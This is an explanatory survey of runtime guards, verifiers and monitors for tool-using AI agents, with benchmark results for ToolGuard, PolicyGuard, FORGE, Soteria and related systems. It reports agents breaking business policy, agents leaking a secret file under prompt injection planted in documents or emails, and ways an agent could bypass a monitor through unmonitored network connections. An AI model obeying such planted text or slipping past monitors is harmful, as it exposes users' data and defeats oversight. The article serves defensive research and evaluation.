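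Agents sometimes accept a customer's claim without checking it. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which an agent changed data without first looking up the facts the policy depends on, but still reached the right result. Depending on the model, this happened in 8% to 17% of the successful conversations that changed data. In one scenario, a customer gives a reservation ID and asks to cancel a booking made "this morning", and the agent cancels it without checking the booking date.

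The guard above does the lookup itself, so it doesn't matter whether the agent did. It reads the same reservation that the tool is about to cancel, so facts about another booking can't affect the result. However, it can't check whether the agent picked the booking the customer meant.

Trusted records can still be missing, and the guard above could then allow a cancellation it should block. If the flight lookup fails and returns an empty list, the code finds no flown segment and treats the trip as unused. A customer who booked yesterday and flew this morning could then cancel. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing or malformed data as an error rather than as a "no", and by blocking the call if any relevant part of the rule produces an error. The cancellation guard needs one extra line to block the call when the flight records did not load.

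### How ToolGuard writes guards

Writing guards by hand gets tedious when an agent has fifty tools. ToolGuard, an IBM system that Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to write them. The system starts from a list that maps each policy rule to the tools it governs, with examples of compliant and violating requests.

Conventional software first generates a code skeleton from the technical description of the tools. The skeleton defines the data types (such as a reservation and its fields), each tool's inputs, and an empty guard for each tool. For the airline, it is more than 800 lines long. It provides real field names, which leaves the model less to invent.

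The model then turns each example into a test that checks for the right answer, before it writes any guard code. The tests can't depend on the live database, so the model also makes up the other tools' replies. For example, a test of the rule on available seats has the flight lookup return two economy seats, tries to book three passengers, and checks that the guard blocks the booking.

Next, the model fills in a separate function for each rule. A type checker looks for code that misuses the data types, and the tests check whether the function gives the right answers. Errors from both go back to the model, which rewrites the function until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. When the agent later calls a tool, the tool's main guard runs all of its rule functions, and the call goes ahead only if they all succeed.

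The model's own tests can't show that a guard is right, because the model bases both on the same reading of the policy. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 more tests by hand for the six airline tools that change data. Given a hand-checked mapping of rules to tools, GPT-4.1 wrote guards that passed 82% of these tests on average, with individual results between 54% and 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guards passed 80%, and GPT-4o's only 31%. When GPT-4o produced the mapping instead, making the whole process automatic, GPT-4.1's guards passed 75%.

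The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped guards from finishing. A crashed guard blocks the request, which is the right result if the request is forbidden but turns away a customer if it is permitted.

Zwerdling and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something that policy forbids. Without guards, the agent succeeded in 45% of attempts and handled 5 of the 22 tasks correctly all ten times (a pass^10 of 0.227). With automatically generated guards, it succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and handled 11 tasks correctly all ten times (a pass^10 of 0.500). Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised the number of tasks it handled correctly every time only to 6.

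This is a large improvement, but a guard's main drawback is that it can block legitimate calls, and the test could not measure this because all 22 tasks called for a refusal. A guard that blocked every call would probably have scored well too.

### The 2026 retest

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard with newer models on all 50 airline tasks, permitted and refusal alike. GPT-5.4 wrote the guards from a mapping that people had curated. The table shows pass^4 without and with them, and the number of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts:

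| Agent | pass^4, all tasks | Refusal tasks always right (of 24) | Permitted tasks always right (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.58 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 → 0.44 | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 |

Refusals improved for every model, which agrees with the 2025 result. But Sonnet already refused correctly on all but one of the refusal tasks, so it could gain only one task from the guards, and it lost eight permitted tasks because of them. The much weaker GPT-5.4-mini had more to gain. Its pass^4 rose from 0.20 to 0.32 because it refused correctly every time on 16 tasks instead of 9, even though it no longer completed any permitted task every time.

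GPT-5.4's pass^4 rose with the guards, but its average success rate fell from 64% to 57.5%. The guards are code and give the same answer in every attempt, so they concentrated the agent's failures in particular tasks, which raises pass^4 for a given average.

According to Kang and colleagues, a guard may block an action that policy permits because it has no access to the conversation. Suppose an agent makes two identical calls to book a flight, one after the customer said "yes" and one without asking. A guard that receives only the call must treat both the same way. Code that ignores the confirmation rule allows the unconfirmed booking, while code that requires evidence of confirmation blocks both bookings because the guard can't receive that evidence.

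A related experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this. When they removed the dialogue from their own verifier's input, the agent failed all 104 attempts at permitted tasks. With the dialogue restored, it succeeded in 26%.

ToolGuard's fixed error messages gave agents little help in recovering from a wrongful block. The guards blocked between 71% and 79% of all attempts to change data, counting both permitted and refusal tasks. On permitted tasks, conversations grew by about four to six turns as agents tried again. In some retries, the agent changed a value in the call but didn't try to supply what was missing. Sonnet also skipped a required lookup before 35.5% of the changes it completed on permitted tasks, up from 14.7% without guards. Kang and colleagues link this to the same way of retrying.

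The retest comes from the developers of a competing system, and its published results don't show how many blocks each rule caused. So although confirmation is the most likely cause of the lost tasks, this hasn't been established. Ordinary coding mistakes may account for some of them, since the 2025 guards also failed more often on permitted requests.

Separate evidence suggests that code checks can improve an agent's performance under the same policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a gate that checks proposed changes against the airline's rules and database, and reports that it raised the average success rate of an agent with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to an agent with 35 billion parameters that already rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the right action depends on noticing a cue in free text, the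 smaller agent did worse with a gate than without one.

These results are reasonably consistent. A guard is most useful when the model often breaks a rule that can be checked against company records. If the model already reliably refuses prohibited requests, builders should add a guard only for a good reason, and test it on permitted requests before switching it on.

### Whether the guards can read the conversation

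Published descriptions of ToolGuard disagree on whether its guards can use the chat history. According to Zwerdling and colleagues, each guard receives the call's arguments, the chat history and access to read-only tools, and can use the history to confirm, for example, the customer's consent. Kang and colleagues write in *POLICYGUARD* that the guards receive no chat history, but in *POLICYGUIDE*, published about two months later, they write that ToolGuard "can use conversation history".

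The released software supports the view that they can't, at least by default. PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the page for version 0.2.17 of the package, documents the call that runs a guard:

```python
await toolguard.guard_toolcall("add_tool", {"a": 5, "b": 4}, invoker)
```

The guard's inputs are the tool's name, its arguments and an "invoker", which the guard can use to run other tools. None of them includes the conversation. The 2025 research version may have worked differently, which would explain why there are two descriptions.

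The invoker lets these guards look up records, so they can do more than the "args only" label in *POLICYGUARD* suggests. In the retest, they made between seven and ten lookups per conversation on permitted tasks, none of them visible to the agent. A guard could also check consent this way if the company's software stored each confirmation as a record linked to the exact booking and action. The company would still need a way to turn the customer's words into that record, or a button for the customer to press.

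The package also includes an optional review of whether code can enforce each rule consistently. Builders should run it and assign any rule that fails to a verifier or a person, because a guard built to enforce such a rule will probably either do nothing or block everyone.

### Checking rules with a logic solver

Some systems write the rule as a logical formula instead of a series of `if` statements. The airline's eligibility rule for cancellations fits on one line:

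allowed ⇔ ¬flown ∧ (recent ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business ∨ covered)

The symbols mean "exactly when" (⇔), "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). "Recent" means booked less than 24 hours ago, and "covered" means the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. For the uninsured ticket booked 30 hours ago, all four conditions in the brackets are false, so the right-hand side is false and the cancellation is not allowed.

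A logic solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or shows that none exist. Kang and colleagues describe Solver-Aided, a system that translates policies into formulas and uses the solver Z3 to check each proposed call. When a call fails, the agent gets back a set of values that breaks the rule, which is precise but doesn't tell the agent what to do next.

For a single booking, the Python guard can do everything a solver can. A solver is more useful before launch, when a builder can use it to check every possible booking at once. Suppose a programmer had put the 24-hour test before the test for flown segments. The builder could use the solver to search for a booking that the guard allows and the formula forbids, and it would find one, such as a trip booked 20 hours ago whose first leg the customer has flown. If the solver shows that no such booking exists,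 the builder knows that the guard never allows what the formula forbids. The builder can find wrongful blocks in the same way, by searching for a booking that the formula allows and the guard blocks.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) uses logic to decide whether an agent may have a tool at all, as well as whether it may make a particular call. It relies on answer set programming, in which a developer writes facts and rules and a solver works out which conclusions are consistent with them. The facts include how a tool behaves when tested, because its description may leave out side effects. The rules can also cover combinations of tools, which a guard written for one tool at a time would miss.

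### Proving that a guard matches its specification

A solver compares code with a formula. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a language model write the formula, the guard and a proof that the two agree. It uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

One example is the retail rule that the refund for a cancelled order must go back to the original payment method. The model first writes this as a formal specification, which amounts to `refund_target == payment_source`. It then writes a guard that takes both values and accepts or rejects the refund. Finally, it writes a proof that, for every possible pair of values, the guard accepts a refund exactly when the specification allows it. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can use the error to correct its work. A person only has to compare the specification with the written policy and doesn't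 need to read the guard's code.

The proof adds little for a rule this small. It is more valuable for something like the telecom manual, which has so many nested conditions that a reviewer could easily overlook a wrong branch.

The proof doesn't cover where the values come from. The refund target is in the tool call, but a language model finds the payment source by reading the conversation so far. In tests, this step made no errors in about 14,600 tool calls. If the payment source hasn't appeared in the conversation, the guard returns "unknown", and in Bhat and colleagues' scheme only a definite violation triggers a correction. A missing value could therefore let a wrong refund through, unless the builder makes "unknown" block the call too.

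The main result comes from a version of the telecom tasks with no customer conversation, in which the agent has all the information at the start. In this version, the average success of a small Qwen3 model rose from 32% to 88%. Guards based on the policy alone raised the score only to 42%. Adding rules that the researchers found by studying failures in recorded runs raised it to 71%, and adding a check for missing steps, based on each task's instructions, raised it to 88%. With proved guards, the full system scored 84%, slightly below the version whose Python guards people had checked by hand. With a simulated customer, policy guards alone raised the score from 25% to 41%, and the full system reached 55%.

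So most of the improvement came from knowledge that was missing from the policy. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A valid proof that the guard enforces "at most 2 GB" would not have helped.

Sankar and colleagues instead use Lean to prove that the program evaluating a policy follows the policy's formal meaning for every possible history of events. A model drafts the policy in Lean, and people review it. The program allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, the call meets every requirement, no prohibition applies and no part of the evaluation ends in an error. Lean checks the general proof when the developers build the policy, so no proving takes place while the customer waits.

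In the tests, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 changes that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the guard, they carried out none. That result follows from the guard's design, so its effect on task success is more informative. The drop in success was almost entirely in retail. With hints, retail success fell by 7.9 points, while airline and telecom success rose by about 2.5 points each.

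A formal policy can also help repair a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a small change that would make the call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. Of 252 blocks caused by a wrong value in the call, it found a provably acceptable change for 88, typically in two thousandths of a second. They ran the search only on recorded conversations, so its effect on live agents is unknown. An automatic repair may also satisfy the policy without doing what the customer wants.

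### The rule as encoded and the rule as meant

A guard guarantees that each call passing through it gets the decision the guard's code prescribes for the facts the guard has read. A proof can also guarantee that the code agrees with a formal specification in every case. Neither guarantees that the specification matches what the company meant, that the records are correct, or that the agent has no other way to reach the same system. Sankar and colleagues attach similar conditions to their proof and note that it can't catch mistakes made in translating the policy.

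Such mistakes occur even in careful work. *Soteria* (2026) describes another system that enforces formal policies. Its developers spent a few hours on each of three benchmarks turning the policy documents into specifications, but while auditing their results they still had to correct some rules and add others they had missed. Sankar and colleagues' Lean policy contains two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own, and these alone stopped 164 calls. A model acting as judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy.

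Even the 24-hour rule can be coded with this kind of error. The benchmark's policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. EST, which is 4 p.m. in New York in mid-May because the city is on daylight time. A ticket that the database shows as booked at 3:30 p.m. New York time the day before would therefore be 24.5 hours old and no longer qualify. If the programmer takes 3 p.m. to be New York time, the guard would calculate the ticket's age as 23.5 hours and let the customer cancel. Both versions compare the age with 24 hours correctly, so a proof of that comparison would not catch the error.

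To catch such errors, someone who knows the policy but has not seen the code should add harder cases to the examples the policy's owner approved for each rule. For cancellations, these could include tickets within an hour of the 24-hour limit, a recent ticket with a flown segment, and several requests the guard must allow.

A guard that was right at launch can also become wrong when the policy changes. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a version of ToolGuard built into a tool for designing agents. One mode generates guards from the policy, and another reuses saved code to run faster. If the airline extended its cancellation window from 24 to 48 hours, the saved guard would keep enforcing the 24-hour limit until someone generated a new guard. Meanwhile, an agent with the new policy in its prompt would promise cancellations to customers who were past the old limit, and the guard would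 block them.

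## Checking rules that depend on earlier events and data sources

Whether an agent should be allowed to email a supplier can depend on what it read beforehand. If it used only a public file, there is nothing to protect. If it read a confidential contract and a document from an outsider, the company should stop the email, because the document may contain planted instructions to send the contract out, an attack known as prompt injection. The tool call can look the same in both cases, so a guard that checks only the call and the company's current records can't distinguish them.

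Ordinary business rules can depend on earlier events too. The retail policy forbids changing an order's address after changing its items. A software company may forbid its coding agent from publishing code that hasn't passed a security scan since the last edit. To enforce such rules, software has to record what happened and which events may have influenced later ones.

### Event graphs and the monitor

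An action's provenance is the record of the earlier messages, documents and tool results that may have influenced it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that provenance lets a policy depend on where a value came from as well as what it contains.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, describes FORGE (originally PCAS), a system they built around this idea. FORGE stores provenance as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. To find what may have influenced the supplier email, FORGE starts at the email and follows the arrows backwards.

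The arrows show possible influence, because nobody can say for certain which parts of a conversation shaped a model's next sentence. FORGE therefore links each message from the model to every message in the history it received. This may block a harmless email, but leaving out an arrow could let a leak through. When several agents work at once, the graph connects them only where one received something from the other. In a log sorted by time, everything one agent did would appear to influence the other's next action.

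A reference monitor, a program that every action must go through, checks the graph. FORGE wraps the functions that run an agent's tools, along with common software libraries for web requests, so a tool can't avoid the check by sending a web request directly. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor pauses the action until the graph is up to date. It then collects facts about the action, its history and the verified identity of whoever is behind it, and uses them to evaluate the policy. The monitor either lets the action run or returns it to the agent with an explanation.

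In one demonstration, a coding agent can publish code only if every edit has passed a security scan. A scan covers only the edits in its history, so it doesn't cover edits made afterwards. In another demonstration, a client can't receive data about an unreleased product unless the reply's history includes a vice president's approval, however the request is worded.

### A policy in Datalog

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language made up of facts and if-then rules. The rule for the supplier email takes three lines:

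```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a),
           Tainted(a),
           HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The rule denies action `a` if it sends something outside the company, untrusted content may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Four more rules define the last two conditions:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, s), Tainted(s).
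HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), HasSecret(s).
```

An event is tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on something tainted. The second condition is recursive, so it covers dependency chains of any length.

Suppose the agent reads a vendor's document and a confidential contract, writes a draft and tries to email it. In simplified form, the monitor has these facts:

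```
UntrustedInput(vendor_doc).
SensitiveInput(contract).
DependsOn(draft, vendor_doc).
DependsOn(draft, contract).
DependsOn(email, draft).
ExternalSend(email).
```

It can then derive the denial in steps:

1. `Tainted(vendor_doc)`, because the document is an untrusted input.
2. `Tainted(draft)`, because the draft depends on the document.
3. `Tainted(email)`, because the email depends on the draft.
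4. `HasSecret(contract)`, because the contract is a sensitive input.
5. `HasSecret(draft)`, because the draft depends on the contract, and then `HasSecret(email)`, because the email depends on the draft.
6. `Deny(email)`, because the email goes outside the company and meets both other conditions.

If the contract were a public file, the fourth step would fail, and so would the denial.

Evaluating a Datalog policy always ends with an answer, whereas the same logic written in Python could run forever if it has a bug. As with a logic solver, builders can also analyse the rules before launch, for example to find redundant ones.

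A policy can also contain `Allow` rules, and both kinds may apply to the same email. Suppose another rule lets sales staff email approved suppliers. FORGE still blocks the email, because a denial overrides any permission. If it derives only a permission, it releases the action, and if it derives neither, a default applies. Permissions tend to be broad, and whoever wrote the sales rule may not have known about the rule against leaks. If permissions overrode denials, the sales rule would remove that protection for every approved supplier. The drawback is that nobody can make an exception just by adding a permission. They have to write it into the prohibition, as FORGE's airline policy does by denying a cancellation unless one of the grounds for cancelling applies.

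### Results in customer service and drug safety

Some later papers quote results from FORGE's first version. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), for example, reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. Those figures match the pass rates on just six tasks, each of which Palumbo and colleagues had chosen to provoke a particular kind of violation. The current version, from October 2026, covers all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with four attempts per task. All agents had the written policy in their prompts, with or without the monitor. The table shows pass^4 before and after adding it:

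| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% → 72% | 77% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% → 62% | 64% → 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 68% | 75% → 77% |
| Average | 58% → 67% | 72% → 75% |

Gemini's fall in the airline tasks was probably due to chance rather than the monitor, because the entire net loss of four tasks came from tasks in which the monitor blocked nothing. Chance may also have raised GPT-5.2's score, since it gained four tasks in which the monitor blocked nothing. Across the three models, the monitor blocked at least one of a model's calls on an airline task in 33 cases. The number of these that the model got right in all four attempts rose from 2 to 17. In the other 117 cases, it fell from 85 to 84.

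Agents usually recovered from a block. The monitor stopped at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline conversations, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. ToolGuard's guards caused Sonnet to fail eight permitted tasks in their 2026 retest. The tests used different models and policies, but FORGE is better placed to check for confirmation because its rules can use the conversation. However, its airline policy accepts a "yes" from anywhere in the conversation, even one about a different booking. Working out what a "yes" refers to requires checking its meaning.

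The test's scores also miss some violations that depend on the order of events. Without the monitor, agents in 11 retail runs changed an order's address after changing its items, and 9 of those runs still received full marks because the final database was correct.

Outside customer service, Palumbo and colleagues tested a drug-safety workflow in which five agents investigate questions such as whether a medicine damages the liver. Only one agent may query a US government database of drug labels, and it needs approval first. Agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs when this rule was only in the prompt, and none in 15 runs with the monitor. They reached the correct answer in every run under both conditions. The rule was somewhat artificial, since the labels are public and the agent was instructed, when blocked, to keep requesting approval until it was granted. The experiment therefore shows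 that the monitor can enforce an approval step, but gives little evidence of how well a real supervisor would use one.

The checks are fast. In the airline tests, the monitor's server took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to decide on a call. The median time per task rose by less than 7% in customer service. Runs of the drug-safety workflow took about a fifth longer, partly because agents needed extra model calls after each block.

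### The price of strictness

In a small test of the email rule, an agent with a prompt forbidding leaks sent a secret file to an attacker in all five attempts. With the monitor, it never sent the file and always completed a harmless task. But that task was emailing a colleague, which the rule could never block because it applies only to outside recipients.

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark for prompt injection in which agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. It hides instructions where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

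Palumbo and colleagues used this benchmark to compare two policies. The stricter one comes from FIDES, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever the data may influence. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the labels most often mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. The FIDES policy forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted content, and forbids sending confidential data to a destination that isn't cleared for it.

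Suppose a user asks the agent to read a supplier's document and email a summary to Maria, whose address is in the request. The strict policy blocks the email because the document is untrusted. FORGE's own provenance policy checks where the address came from. It allows the email because the user supplied the address, but would block an email to an address that came from the document. It also blocks consequential kinds of action, such as deletions, unless the user asked for them in the original request.

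Some requests don't name their target. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a fresh listing would show a new largest file, which the agent might then delete too. To prevent this, FORGE blocks a deletion if any listing in the agent's context shows a different file as the largest.

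All the agents in the test ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Set-up | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 84% | 73% | 14% |
| Provenance policy | 63% | 64% | 0.9% |
| Strict information-flow policy | 33% | 34% | 0.6% |

The strict policy was hardly any safer than the provenance policy, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The provenance policy also lowered task completion, by 21 points when there was no attack, which is the situation most agents are in most of the time. Agents recovered from blocked calls much less often than in customer service. When the provenance policy blocked a call in an attack-free run, the agent completed the task only 36 times out of 151. An airline agent can often fix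 its mistake, for example by asking for a confirmation it forgot, but in AgentDojo the policy often blocks the action the user wanted.

The 33% applies only to FIDES's rules, not the full system. FIDES can also hide untrusted tool results from the model that plans the work, so that reading a document doesn't taint everything afterwards. Its developers report only a modest loss of completed tasks. Newer models might resist more attacks without a monitor, in which case either policy would help less.

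Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* why strict rules become more restrictive as work goes on. Labels spread with the data and never come off, a problem they call label creep. In their simulations, how far labels spread depended strongly on the size of the system and how designers divided tools among agents. For instance, a company could use an agent that cannot send email to read outside documents. Design reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so they argue that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels. One example would be a redaction tool that deletes customer names from a report before it goes out.

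### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor that rules on one tool call at a time may stop an agent halfway through a job, after the agent has made changes it can't reverse. *Soteria* describes a system that checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a set of steps with conditions for moving between them, much like a process definition in an older workflow engine. Unlike in those engines, a model writes a new plan for each request.

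In one example, a customer wants to cancel a booking. The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels if the booking is less than a day old, but it does not check whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. To find such mistakes, Soteria works out which calls could occur on each path through the plan. The rule then requires every cancellation call to come after a check that found no flown segments on the same reservation. Dafny, an automatic proof checker, finds a path that breaks the rule, so Soteria rejects the plan and returns the error to the model. The model can try again up to eight times.

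Soteria can also require later actions. One of its rules has the agent read a file back after writing it, to confirm that the contents are right. A guard on the writing tool can't ensure this, because the read happens after the guard has finished. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes the read.

A model may depart from a verified plan, or fail to produce one within its retries, so Soteria also uses a runtime monitor to check each call as it happens. In 50 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke the airline rules 13 times when it followed an unchecked plan, 10 times with plan checking alone, and not at all with both plan checking and the runtime monitor.

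Across 207 airline, retail and office-type tasks, none of the four models broke an encoded rule when running with Soteria. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88% on airline tasks and from 46% to 90% on retail tasks. The retail gain partly reflects a weak starting point. Without Soteria, Opus 4.6 often transferred customers to a human and completed only 54% of the retail tasks, even when completions with violations are counted. The older Opus 4.5 completed 88% of them in FORGE's test, also without a monitor. The Soteria tests used low reasoning effort, which may account for some of the difference.

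Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is less certain for weaker models. Over five airline runs with a smaller planning budget, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51% with Soteria and 48% with AgentSpec, a monitor that checks calls against rules without a plan, but that difference could be chance. Planning is also expensive in conversations because the model writes a new plan after each customer reply. For Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

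### When a label is only probably right

FORGE's rules treat a file as either sensitive or not, but in practice the label may come from a classifier that returns a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows that converting each probability to a yes or no too early can let a risky message through. Suppose an outgoing message draws on two earlier ones, one with a 45% chance of containing a company secret and the other with a 25% chance. If the cut-off is 50%, both count as harmless and the message goes out, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

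Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk consistent with them. In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to an outside vendor. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these are independent, the calculation is:

- Sensitive data from A survives redaction: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
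- The result is sensitive: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the redaction tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. The chance that A's data survives could then be 10% instead of 9%. In the worst case, the risk from A also never coincides with the risk from B, so the two add up:

- Highest possible risk: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30

A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this transfer under the worst-case calculation but allow it at 27.2%. The gap can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice and the runs are assumed to be independent, the calculated failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

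Calculating the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, over a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that may overstate the risk but never understates it. The calculation took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on two sets of agent tasks, which is far slower than FORGE's checks but probably acceptable before an important action. In one set, at the strictest setting, yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the actions that should have been blocked, while the new method missed none.

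However, the test used randomly generated probabilities and judged the shortcut against the exact worst-case calculation. It shows that the shortcut is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the shortcut would stop. The method may also become useless in long runs, because the worst-case risk can climb towards 100% as the agent combines more files. The monitor would then block every transfer.

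### What the guarantee depends on

As with a proved guard, FORGE's guarantee that no forbidden action will run holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and both the facts and the policy are correct.

An agent that can run its own code may be able to open a network connection that bypasses the libraries FORGE monitors. The monitor also has no control over the agent's written answers. In AgentDojo, all the attacks that still had an effect under the full provenance setup came from one travel task, where the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent could do this without calling a tool, just as Air Canada's chatbot could misstate a refund rule without changing a booking.

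The facts can be wrong if someone mislabels a file or the graph misses a connection. Connections are easiest to miss when influence is indirect or delayed, such as when an agent saves a note on Monday and acts on it on Thursday. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for these connections in recorded runs. On 400 test scenarios, it detected influence with an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. NeuroTaint's developers created the scenarios and focused on the kinds of influence the tool was designed to find, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Because NeuroTaint works after the event, it can reveal missing connections but can't stop the action.

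A system can report full compliance even when its rules have gaps. *Soteria* reports 100% compliance with its 24 airline rules, but its cancellation rule accepts any booking with insurance, even if the insurance doesn't cover the customer's reason. An agent could cancel an insured ticket because the customer had changed their mind, and Soteria would count this as compliant.

A policy can also be too strict. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times and tested each version on 15 conversations. Two versions succeeded on all 15, as did the hand-written policy, but the worst succeeded on only 10. Seven of the eight failures across all five versions were wrongly blocked cancellations in the same task. The faulty rules required a covered reason for every cancellation, or a "yes" in the customer's latest message. During development, the same model also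 judged recorded decisions against the written policy, and each version matched all of its verdicts. But the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all forbidden, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed too.

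## Checking what was said and the order of steps

An airline agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A program that searches the customer's messages for "yes" will miss the agreement in "go for it" and wrongly accept "yes, that's my booking, but how much would I get back?" Searching for more phrases catches more real agreement, but also more false agreement. Kang and colleagues point out that FORGE's first version relied on keyword lists for its airline policy, although its event graph held the full text of every message.

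The usual way to check what was said is with a verifier, a second model call that can recognise a paraphrase. The verifier can also make mistakes, so it brings back some of the unreliability that code guards avoid.

### A verifier before each change

PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, places a verifier between the agent and the company's systems. Lookups go through without a check. When the agent proposes a call that would change data, software pauses it and gives the verifier the call, the written policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far, including tool results. The verifier marks each checklist item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. It is instructed to accept facts only from tool results, not from the customer's claims.

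Suppose the agent has searched for flights and tries to book one without offering insurance or showing the customer a summary. The verifier marks the search as met and the other two items as not met. It blocks the booking and sends the agent a message of one to three sentences that lists the missing steps. The agent can then offer the insurance, show the summary and try again.

The table shows results on the 50 airline tasks without and with PolicyGuard. In each row, the agent and the verifier used the same model.

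| Agent | pass^4, all tasks | Refusal tasks always right (of 24) | Permitted tasks always right (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

PolicyGuard therefore avoided the losses on permitted tasks that ToolGuard's guards caused for Sonnet and Gemini. Most of its benefit came from refusals. Gemini's average success rate hardly changed (70% without the verifier, 69.5% with it), but its failures fell on fewer tasks, which raised pass^4.

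The gains for single models are uncertain because there are only 50 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 12-point gain runs from 2 to 24 points, and Gemini's runs from 0 to 26. Kang and colleagues ran Sonnet four more times in each condition and found an average success gain of 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5. Across the three models, 20 tasks passed all four attempts only with the verifier and 5 only without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). That test counts the same task separately for each model, so the p-value probably makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The small gain on permitted tasks could easily be due to chance.

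A separate verifier also did better than a second check by the agent, which raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by only 4 points. The difference is four tasks on one model, so it is only suggestive.

The verifier needs to see the dialogue. When Kang and colleagues hid it from the verifier, the agent completed no permitted tasks. Even with the dialogue, a verifier that had the policy but no checklist blocked too many calls. GPT-5.4 completed 26% of its attempts at permitted tasks, compared with 43% with no verifier. Adding the checklist raised this to 44%. When the verifier had the checklist but not the policy text, and had to block the call if any item was unmet, the agent completed only 29%. A builder should give the verifier both the policy and the checklist, and have it use the policy to decide when a checklist item doesn't apply.

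PolicyGuard's checks added only about one cent to the cost of an average airline conversation with GPT-5.4 and lengthened it from 32 to 45 seconds. Using a smaller verifier, GPT-5.4-mini, cut the typical delay per approved call from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds but halved the 12-point gain.

### Why a check on the last action can come too late

PolicyGuard barely helped in telecom, where GPT-5.4's pass^4 rose from 19.3% to 20.2%. The telecom policy often prescribes an order of steps, and in many of those steps the agent makes no call that changes data.

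A late check can still repair an omission if order doesn't matter. An agent that tries to cancel a booking without consent can still ask for consent and then cancel. But suppose a support agent tells a customer to reset the phone's network settings before finding out what is wrong, and the customer does so before the agent proposes a change to the account. A verifier that reads the conversation can block the account change, but no later step can put the diagnosis before the reset.

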